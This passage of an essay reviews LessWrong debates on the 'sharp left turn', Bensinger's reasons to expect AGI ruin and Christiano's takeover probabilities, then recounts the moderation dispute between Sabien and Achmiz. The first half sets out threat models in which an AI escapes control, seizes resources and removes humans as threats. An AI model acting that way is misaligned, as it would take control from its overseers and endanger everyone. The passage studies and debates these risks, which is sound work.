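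Mowshowitz also thought Pope's three conditions were too strict. He argued that an inner process could be dangerous even if nobody created it deliberately, and that it would need only enough of an advantage to escape control, not a billionfold one. Pope answered that he had listed what it would take to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, not everything that could go wrong. Mowshowitz also argued that many fast copies of a human-level AI researcher could speed up progress by orders of magnitude, which seemed to him a sharp enough turn. Pope replied that fast progress alone was not a sharp left turn, because alignment also has to fail at the same time. Mowshowitz noted that the techniques in the 88 pairings had all worked on systems of similar ability, while the theory predicts failure at a much higher level of ability.

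Other members questioned whether humans had strayed from evolution's target. There are about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so measured by population, human genes have done extremely well. Critics replied that birth rates in rich countries are too low to sustain their populations, and that humanity could still destroy itself. The dispute seems hard to settle because evolution had no intention to judge the outcome against.

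### Reasoning models and learning without a teacher

After companies began training models to reason at length, a commenter asked whether Pope's two levels had returned. A model may try several approaches to a problem and correct its own mistakes over thousands of words. Training then adjusts the model slightly based on whether the final answer was right, and the reasoning is lost, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

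Another commenter gave two reasons to doubt the comparison. Developers can train a model on the content of its reasoning, whereas evolution can't copy an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values when it starts a new problem. In addition, a chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long would give 100,000 inner steps for one adjustment, about 12,000 times fewer than in Pope's estimate for a human life.

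An example from Kulveit's reply may be a better parallel. If a user explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens another chat, the new chat doesn't carry the explanation over. Pope was right that models kept what they learned during training, but they mostly lost what they learned afterward in chats like this. An AI that kept such lessons and built on them would be free of a bottleneck much like the one Pope described in animals, though nobody knows how much it would gain.

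Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns, focused on this kind of learning in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025). He agreed with Pope that evolution was a poor analogy for training AI, but thought Pope had left out part of what makes human knowledge grow. People generate ideas, as language models do, but they also judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Byrnes did not think the AI systems of the time could do this to any significant degree.

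He accepted that AI could improve by itself where software can check the answers, as in chess or formal proofs. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures, but mathematics is the easiest case for his theory. A field such as philosophy or military strategy, where software can't check the answers, is a harder test. METR's evidence that models are weak on judgement fits this distinction.

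Byrnes imagined a designer called Ev in place of evolution. Ev built human brains 100,000 years ago, with drives that led people to survive and have children in the Africa of that time, and then left. When she came back, she found contraceptives, ice cream and video games. She had chosen every drive herself but hadn't foreseen what people would do with them after inventing so many new options. Byrnes thought AI developers could be surprised in the same way, because an AI that keeps making discoveries also keeps creating situations that nobody trained it for.

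Byrnes took seriously the objection that developers can watch their systems more closely than Ev did. He also considered Pope and Beren Millidge's argument that alignment spreads further than ability, the opposite of Soares's claim. People usually know what they want before they know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly plague can still be firmly against making one, and an AI could learn that preference early. Byrnes thought this would work well while people check each new discovery, but he doubted they would keep checking once AI could make discoveries alone.

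A reader of the 2025 review was more hopeful, because language models learn human values in far more detail than Ev's few drives could convey, and because each generation had improved only gradually. Byrnes replied that this evidence came from systems that predated the change he was worried about. He guessed that the change would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but he expected people to waste that time.

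### Bensinger's ten reasons

Most readers outside the forum encountered the conclusion that AI would kill everyone before they saw the arguments for it. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He expected such an AI to be indifferent to people rather than hate them, and to use the atoms in their bodies for something else. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

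MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) makes the reasoning behind that conclusion easier to follow. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, gave ten reasons that together form one argument.

Bensinger began by pointing out that human brains can do astrophysics and every other science, even though evolution never selected people for astrophysics. He expected people to build an AI that could match smart humans across a whole hard science, quite possibly within 5 to 15 years. He thought it would overtake them immediately or very soon afterward, because humans can hold only a few things in mind at once and developers can tune software for science and run it on more computers. In the board game Go, AI had gone from losing to professionals to beating everyone within about a year.

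Bensinger then asked readers to imagine picking a plan at random, favouring short ones, from all the plans that would succeed at some extremely hard task, such as running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. He thought carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone. Because of instrumental convergence, such plans tend to include seizing resources and removing threats, and humans are both a resource and a threat. Human plans are usually safer because people share complicated mental machinery that makes them care about one another. He didn't expect current training methods to reproduce that machinery. A model could imitate people well without it, just as a program can predict the weather without being a cloud.

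He also argued that people would probably not fix this in time. Nobody knew how to align such a system. Developers could reward good behaviour, but they could not directly choose a model's goals or inspect its thoughts to check them. They also could not safely give it real examples of killing people to learn from. Complex new software usually fails in ways its makers didn't expect, and the companies building AI were racing one another. Neither the field nor the wider world was taking the danger seriously, and many people who did take it seriously wanted experimental proof of harm first.

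Several commenters disputed the claim about speed. One observed that most of Bensinger's reasons show that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, not that AI will get there quickly. Language models had been improving fairly steadily, and another commenter argued that with gradual progress people could deal with problems as they appeared, as they had with earlier technologies. A third pointed out that intelligence can't speed up an hour-long centrifuge run. This is a serious gap in Bensinger's argument, because nearly every later step is less frightening if people have time to correct mistakes.

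Pope objected to the random plans, arguing that training doesn't pick at random from everything that works, and that human plans don't look random even though human brains also came out of a search. Others added that language models learn from human writing and may pick up human ways of thinking. A defender of Bensinger replied that AI plans would still differ from human plans much more than people's plans differ from each other, and that anyone who expected things to go well should have to prove it. The thought experiment does show that a plan can succeed without being safe, but it can't settle whether trained AI systems would choose such plans, because that depends on how training works.

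The disagreement has continued since then, and Yudkowsky and Soares made their case at length in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticised one of the book's central arguments. It is part of his series on controlling AI systems' motives and options well enough to use their labour safely.

Bensinger also quoted an exchange in which Aryeh Englander asked Yudkowsky why he was so sure, when other thoughtful people had quite different theories and most of them implied less risk. Yudkowsky answered that uncertainty doesn't help someone who has to hit a small target, and that a person unsure how rockets work should not expect to land one safely. Englander replied that some of the other theories denied that AI was like a rocket at all, so giving them any weight should lower the estimate of risk. Englander seems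 right, because the rocket argument works only for someone who already accepts that a good outcome is a small target.

### Christiano's probabilities

In late April, Paul Christiano, who had proposed IDA, gave separate estimates for outcomes that people often lumped together as "doom". He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How he reached it |
|---|---|---|
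| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that people build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from deaths with other causes, 15% from other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

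The outcomes overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added. The estimate for mass death is lower than the one for a ruined future partly because Christiano thought AI might take over and leave people alive. He saw several plausible reasons for AI systems to care about humans a little, which might be enough for them to spare people. One reader, who put the chance of a ruined future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than 50%, and was surprised that their estimates were so close.

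Christiano warned against reading much into the exact numbers, saying he might answer 50% one day and 66% the next. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his own work. Another researcher gave similar estimates, including 24% for a takeover, and guessed that the agreement mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are.

The main disagreement was about what would happen by default. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. A more pessimistic commenter put the chance of disaster at at least 95% if efforts to govern AI were ineffective. These estimates aren't quite comparable, because the commenter counted efforts as ineffective if they fell short of what the danger required, which makes a high number almost automatic. But Christiano agreed that they also differed on substance. He had heard no convincing argument that takeover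 was very likely by default, and he thought companies might solve the problem just by trying to make good products. He had little sympathy for confidence that the problem would be either hard or easy.

He thought the answer depended on questions such as whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones, and how much useful work AI could do before it could take over. Researchers can study these questions to some extent on models too weak to be dangerous. Soares and Bensinger thought good results from weak models were little evidence about strong ones, because they expected alignment to fail only at a much higher level of ability. Pope and Christiano expected more of what researchers learn from weak models to apply to strong ones.

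The two sides disagreed less about the speed of AI progress than they appeared to. In a footnote, Bensinger said that, as he understood it, Christiano also expected little time between AI that matches human scientists and superintelligence. Christiano hoped that several decades would pass between GPT-4 and the first AI to match human scientists. Less than four years later, agents can finish a week's work, and that much time for preparation looks unlikely.

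## The dispute between Duncan Sabien and Said Achmiz, and the moderators' rulings

In April 2023, two of LessWrong's best-known members, Duncan Sabien and Said Achmiz, were quarrelling over how people on the site should argue. Sabien wrote long posts, many of which had ranked highly in the forum's annual review. Achmiz, a member since 2010, mostly wrote comments. He also helped maintain GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read the forum, and a website that hosts the Sequences. Raemon, a moderator, thought both men were probably among the five members who had drawn the most complaints since the site's revival.

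### What each man wanted

Sabien cared most about misrepresentation. If someone misstated another member's view, he wanted a correction within about a day, before other readers accepted the false version. He also thought critics should do some of the work of understanding an author. He objected to people who spent most of their time on the site asking others to explain themselves, though he had nothing against asking for examples.

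Achmiz thought that a sound idea should survive simple questions. In 2020 he wrote that authors always have an obligation to respond when someone asks for examples of a claim or a definition of an unclear term. If they don't, he wrote, "the author should be interpreted as ignorant". He explained the same day that a later post could contain the answer, or the author could endorse somebody else's.

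A question like "What are some examples?" takes seconds to write but may take an hour to answer. Achmiz thought such questions helped everyone reading, while Sabien thought a long run of them from one person divided the work unfairly.

### How the quarrel grew

Raemon summarized the events in *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads* (2023). Sabien published "Basics of Rationalist Discourse", his guidelines for discussion, and Achmiz criticized it in the comments. Zack Davis, a long-standing member and a friend of Achmiz, responded with a post called "'Rationalist Discourse' Is Like 'Physicist Motors'". Sabien and Achmiz argued again in the comments on that post until Sabien said goodbye. Raemon assumed that Sabien then banned Achmiz from commenting on his posts, using the "author ban" feature available to established authors.

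The ban became a wider issue in April, when a member suggested making "Basics" a site-wide standard. Achmiz objected that LessWrong shouldn't take its rules from a post that some members in good standing could not discuss. Sabien had barred Davis from the post too. Raemon partly agreed. He thought authors should be free to avoid people they found annoying, but that posts pushing for new site rules should be open to all. The software could not make that exception.

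Achmiz also argued that Sabien banned people for criticizing him, which Sabien denied. Sabien asked the moderators for help. On 6 April Raemon asked Achmiz to drop the subject, and Achmiz did. Sabien was still dissatisfied, because no moderator had said that Achmiz's comments fell below the site's standards.

Sabien then published "Killing Socrates", about a general pattern of commenting. It didn't name Achmiz, but commenters did, and they began to discuss whether he made LessWrong better or worse. Achmiz could not reply there. Raemon thought the post was a thinly veiled attempt to turn people against him.

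The worst exchange came under a post by the member gjm about one of the principles in "Basics". Achmiz complained of proposed norms such as "don't ask people for examples of their claims". When gjm called this a straw man, Achmiz answered that Sabien had clearly said he found a comment unacceptable if it only asked for examples. Sabien accused him of lying or failing to read properly. Achmiz linked to four passages as evidence, and Sabien called that a blatant falsehood.

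Vaniver, another moderator, went through the exchange line by line. Sabien objected to critics who only ask for examples, and Achmiz's first version of this objection had left out the "only". But all four passages supported the narrower claim, so Vaniver did not think Achmiz had told a blatant falsehood. Achmiz agreed that his first wording was a straw man if taken literally, and that he should have admitted this at once. Sabien agreed that it would have been better to point out the missing word calmly. He said he would have done so about twenty exchanges earlier, but had come to expect this to produce only more argument. Vaniver's reading is persuasive because it explains how each man could think the other was obviously unfair.

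### The first ruling

The moderators usually checked bigger decisions with one another, as Ruby had explained that month, and they met for about two hours to discuss this one. Raemon opened the public thread on 14 April. His *Preliminary Verdict* (2023) allowed each man two more comments in the thread and otherwise suspended both until they had agreed with the moderators on one of these:

- a credible commitment to change their behaviour significantly;
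- a technical limit that would work whatever they did;
- an end to commenting on other people's posts, though they could still write their own.

Raemon was acting on about six years of history, during which the team had spent hundreds of hours on Sabien and Achmiz. He said he wasn't ruling on who was right. For that month's quarrel alone, he would have suspended one or both for a week at most. He said both men obeyed the rules, but compared them to people trying to be good citizens of a different country from the one the moderators wanted.

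He agreed with Sabien that misrepresentation was bad, but had not seen anyone else argue that moderators should treat it as so urgent. The moderators would usually not step in. He advised members to strongly downvote a misrepresentation, say once that it was false, and move on.

Sabien expected to be fine with most versions of the three options. He predicted that many good contributors who had left would have been more likely to stay if the site had moved even partway towards his standards. He suggested asking ten or so of them, and said he would take it seriously if, say, five out of eight disagreed. Raemon wanted to ask the narrower question of whether people would still share Sabien's particular concerns once moderation became stricter in general. Sabien's proposal was good because it would have tested a claim that both sides were otherwise judging from memory.

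Commenters disagreed about whether moderators should intervene in the way Sabien wanted. One said they often stayed out of discussions because nobody would step in if things went badly, and that they would take part about ten times as much if moderators did. Another was alarmed that the moderators even aspired to police straw men. This commenter argued that people often disagree about whether something is a straw man, and that only open discussion could settle it.

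### The warning to Sabien

About a week later, the moderators replaced the joint verdict with separate notices. In the notice for Sabien, Ruby sympathized with many of his complaints about Achmiz but said that the way Sabien defended himself had been too disruptive. Sabien had argued at length, demanded quick action, said he would treat Achmiz as an intentional liar, and said he would rather see both of them banned than neither. Ruby thought many of Sabien's actions would have been fine individually but had together escalated the conflict.

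Ruby and at least three other people were afraid of conflict with Sabien. This was a particular problem because he often wrote about how members should behave, and people who disagreed might keep quiet. The moderators had also spent more than 40 hours on the dispute in two weeks. Ruby said it would have taken them far less time if Sabien had pointed to a thread and asked for a response within two months.

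The notice warned him but did not impose a rate limit. It named two kinds of behaviour that would lead to "rate limits or bans of escalating duration". The first was advocating norms while acting in ways that Ruby expected to make users afraid to engage with him. The second was demanding fast responses that took up an unreasonable amount of the moderators' time. On the second, Ruby told him he was "basically out of budget for a long while now".

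Sabien replied to Ruby that he accepted the warning, largely endorsed it and felt fairly treated, including by the week's suspension. He later left LessWrong, which lists his account as "Duncan Sabien (Deactivated)". A commenter in 2025 remembered him leaving shortly after the dispute, but given his reply to Ruby, the warning may not be why he left.

Some members had wanted Sabien to stay. One wrote that he was pushing back against a slow decline in the site's quality, and that any useful correction involves some confrontation. This member would have been happy to ask Sabien to take a break if a dozen people had been doing the same work, but thought hardly anyone else was.

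### Three comments per post per week

Raemon limited Achmiz to three comments a week on any one post, based on a pattern Habryka had described three years earlier. In Habryka's account, Achmiz asks a good question that many people upvote, and the author replies. Achmiz says the reply doesn't help, and the author tries again with fewer readers following. After several rounds, everyone is frustrated. Raemon's main example was a thread on Circling, a group conversation practice, where Achmiz had asked for cases in which social manipulation was good. When Sarah Constantin and another member offered some, he questioned both their examples and their experience.

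Raemon approved of asking for examples but objected to the idea that authors had to respond. An author might be busy, expect an unproductive conversation, or be writing for people who already knew the basics. He believed that Achmiz's comments made authors feel obliged to answer, whether or not Achmiz intended it, and that people would write more if they felt free to ignore critics.

Three comments were enough for a question, a reply from the author and a response, which was usually the useful part. Achmiz could still write posts. The moderators had already spent over 100 hours discussing his conduct with him, and Raemon thought it was closer to 200. Raemon would have considered a ban reasonable if the moderators had only had the older tools.

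Raemon admitted that he could not remember many more examples of the pattern offhand. He thought it had been more common five years earlier, and he wasn't confident that Achmiz had shown it strongly in the period before the quarrel. About three years had passed without trouble after the first formal warning. Raemon offered to lift the limit if Achmiz could show that he would stop implying that authors must reply. These admissions make the limit look more like a precaution than a response to anything Achmiz had done recently.

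### Objections to the limit

Davis asked why the site needed a special restriction when any established author could already ban Achmiz from their own posts. Achmiz had been a member for 13 years and had 13,500 karma, and people who disliked his comments could downvote them. Habryka answered that most authors, especially new ones, don't know the regular commenters well enough to guess whom they will regret talking to. He saw the limit as a better default. Authors could still ban Achmiz completely, and the team was adding a way for them to lift the limit on their own posts. Habryka's argument is reasonable for new authors, but it does less to justify a limit on the posts of authors who knew Achmiz well.

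Gwern, a well-known essayist and longtime member, wrote that asking for examples was one of the skills LessWrong most lacked, and that he would have asked for three. He thought authors should either provide them or admit that they were speculating. Raemon and Sabien agreed that such requests were good in general, but Sabien saw a problem when they made up 85% or more of what someone contributed.

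Achmiz made the simplest suggestion. If the moderators were worried that new authors felt obliged to answer him, they could tell those authors that they didn't have to. Habryka thought a notice on every comment form would add clutter and make a minor norm look like a major one. Raemon liked a more limited version, a message that would appear after someone had downvoted and replied to the same person twice in a thread. Achmiz thought that could work. It would have directly addressed the harm Raemon described and applied to everyone.

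Another member pointed out that the best conversations can run to thirty comments, and guessed that 90% of what the rule blocked would be perfectly good. A separate worry was that when authors can ban commenters, readers of a post with no critical comments can't tell whether nobody found a flaw or the author has banned the people most likely to find one.

Habryka had also suggested to Raemon paying Achmiz between $10,000 and $100,000 to comment differently or less often. He reasoned that the staff time already spent was worth at least $10,000. Several members were astonished, and one pointed out that the plan would reward people for being just annoying enough to get paid.

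The limit expired after three months. Raemon said he did not plan to renew it unless a problem came up.

### The three-year ban

In August 2025 Habryka banned Achmiz for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), he said that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to turn Achmiz into what he considered a good commenter, and that he was giving up. He also listed the earlier disputes.

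| When | What happened | Length of the thread |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A moderator told Achmiz to change or face a ban | not given |
| 2018 | Another moderator wrote him a long warning | 32,000 words |
| New Year 2020 | Habryka wrote about 40 comments arguing with him about his style | 35,000 words |
| 2023 | The dispute with Sabien led to the three-comment limit | 64,000 words |
| Summer 2025 | An author banned Achmiz from his posts, and members argued again about author bans | 61,000 words |

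Habryka said a forum can go wrong when people tear each other down with vague contempt, or when they protect each other's reputations with vague praise. He accepted that Achmiz helped to prevent the vague praise, but thought Achmiz pushed LessWrong towards the contempt. He estimated that a good answer to a critical comment takes about five times as long to write as the comment. Critics can also leave a discussion whenever they like, while authors feel they have to stay. Habryka said that Achmiz's questions implied that an author had done something wrong, and that Achmiz then denied implying anything, which made the accusation impossible to answer.

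Habryka also argued that misconduct which is hard to catch needs a harsher punishment. To deter someone, the punishment has to exceed what they gain divided by the probability that moderators catch them. If moderators catch one case in four, it has to be more than four times the gain. A commenter replied that moderators are also more likely to punish innocent people when misconduct is hard to identify. Habryka agreed that his calculation had left this out. The omission is serious here because the charge depended so much on what Achmiz's comments implied.

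The immediate cause was how Achmiz responded when authors banned him. According to Habryka, Achmiz had improved for a few months after the 2023 limit, then gone back to saying that authors who banned him deserved censure. Habryka considered appointing independent judges, but decided that he should answer for the decision himself.

Habryka said in the comments that the quarrel with Sabien had played no substantial part in Achmiz's ban, though many readers assumed otherwise. He found Achmiz's behaviour in the quarrel unusually understandable because he had himself been drawn into aggressive conflicts with Sabien. His best guess was that the moderators would have banned Achmiz somewhat earlier without the quarrel.

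Reactions were mixed. One member quit in protest. Another, who had drifted away years before, said fear of Achmiz was about an eighth of the reason. A third predicted that the site would now get less criticism rather than better criticism, because critics get little credit for sinking a bad post that everyone then forgets. Habryka disagreed, saying that he and others wrote more criticism when they didn't have to deal with threads like these.

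### Achmiz's answer and Davis's critique

Achmiz objected first to Habryka's claim that he had failed to "understand and learn". He said they had simply disagreed about how to run a forum. He denied calling for anyone's censure and listed alternatives to a ban, such as a proper ignore function, separate sections with different standards, and explicit rules against particular kinds of comment.

Achmiz also challenged one of Habryka's main examples, a 2018 thread in which Habryka said Achmiz had refused to do much intellectual work. Achmiz counted more than a dozen further comments there, totaling nearly 6,000 words. Davis later found that Habryka had called one of them "a great comment" at the time. Achmiz and Davis clearly have the better case on this example.

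Davis's full response, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, appeared in May or early June 2026. He wrote openly as a friend and collaborator of Achmiz, and argued that Habryka kept describing Achmiz's dismissals of authors' replies without asking whether the dismissals were justified. In the 2018 thread, an author had said that his explanation of yeast would let readers make cider, and Achmiz pointed to instructions saying that simple methods give poor results. Davis considered this an ordinary factual disagreement and thought the moderators should have cared who was right.

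Davis also checked Habryka's claim that many top authors gave Achmiz as a main reason for not posting. Habryka had named the blogger Scott Alexander, among others. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and could not remember any personal experience with him, though he later added that he basically trusted Habryka's memory of their conversation. Another author on the list, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had become positive. Several authors had complained about Achmiz, and one thanked the moderators for the ban. But Davis found only one clear case of a top author withholding work because of Achmiz. Sabien had told Achmiz that he kept an essay off LessWrong because of him.

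Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints from authors, because he had seen enough of Achmiz's comments himself. Davis replied that if the comments were as damaging as Habryka believed, prominent authors should have been complaining, so the weak evidence of complaints counted against Habryka's theory. It does count against the theory, but only to a degree, because authors could have left quietly without complaining.

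Davis repeated his 2023 argument that author bans were enough. Eight users had banned Achmiz from their posts, and Davis thought Achmiz had good reasons to comment on the bans elsewhere, such as explaining why he could no longer reply. A permanent version of the three-comment limit might have been a better compromise. It would have protected authors who didn't know Achmiz while still allowing his first questions, which even Raemon valued. He could still have criticized author bans on his own page, but forum members should be able to criticize the forum's rules.
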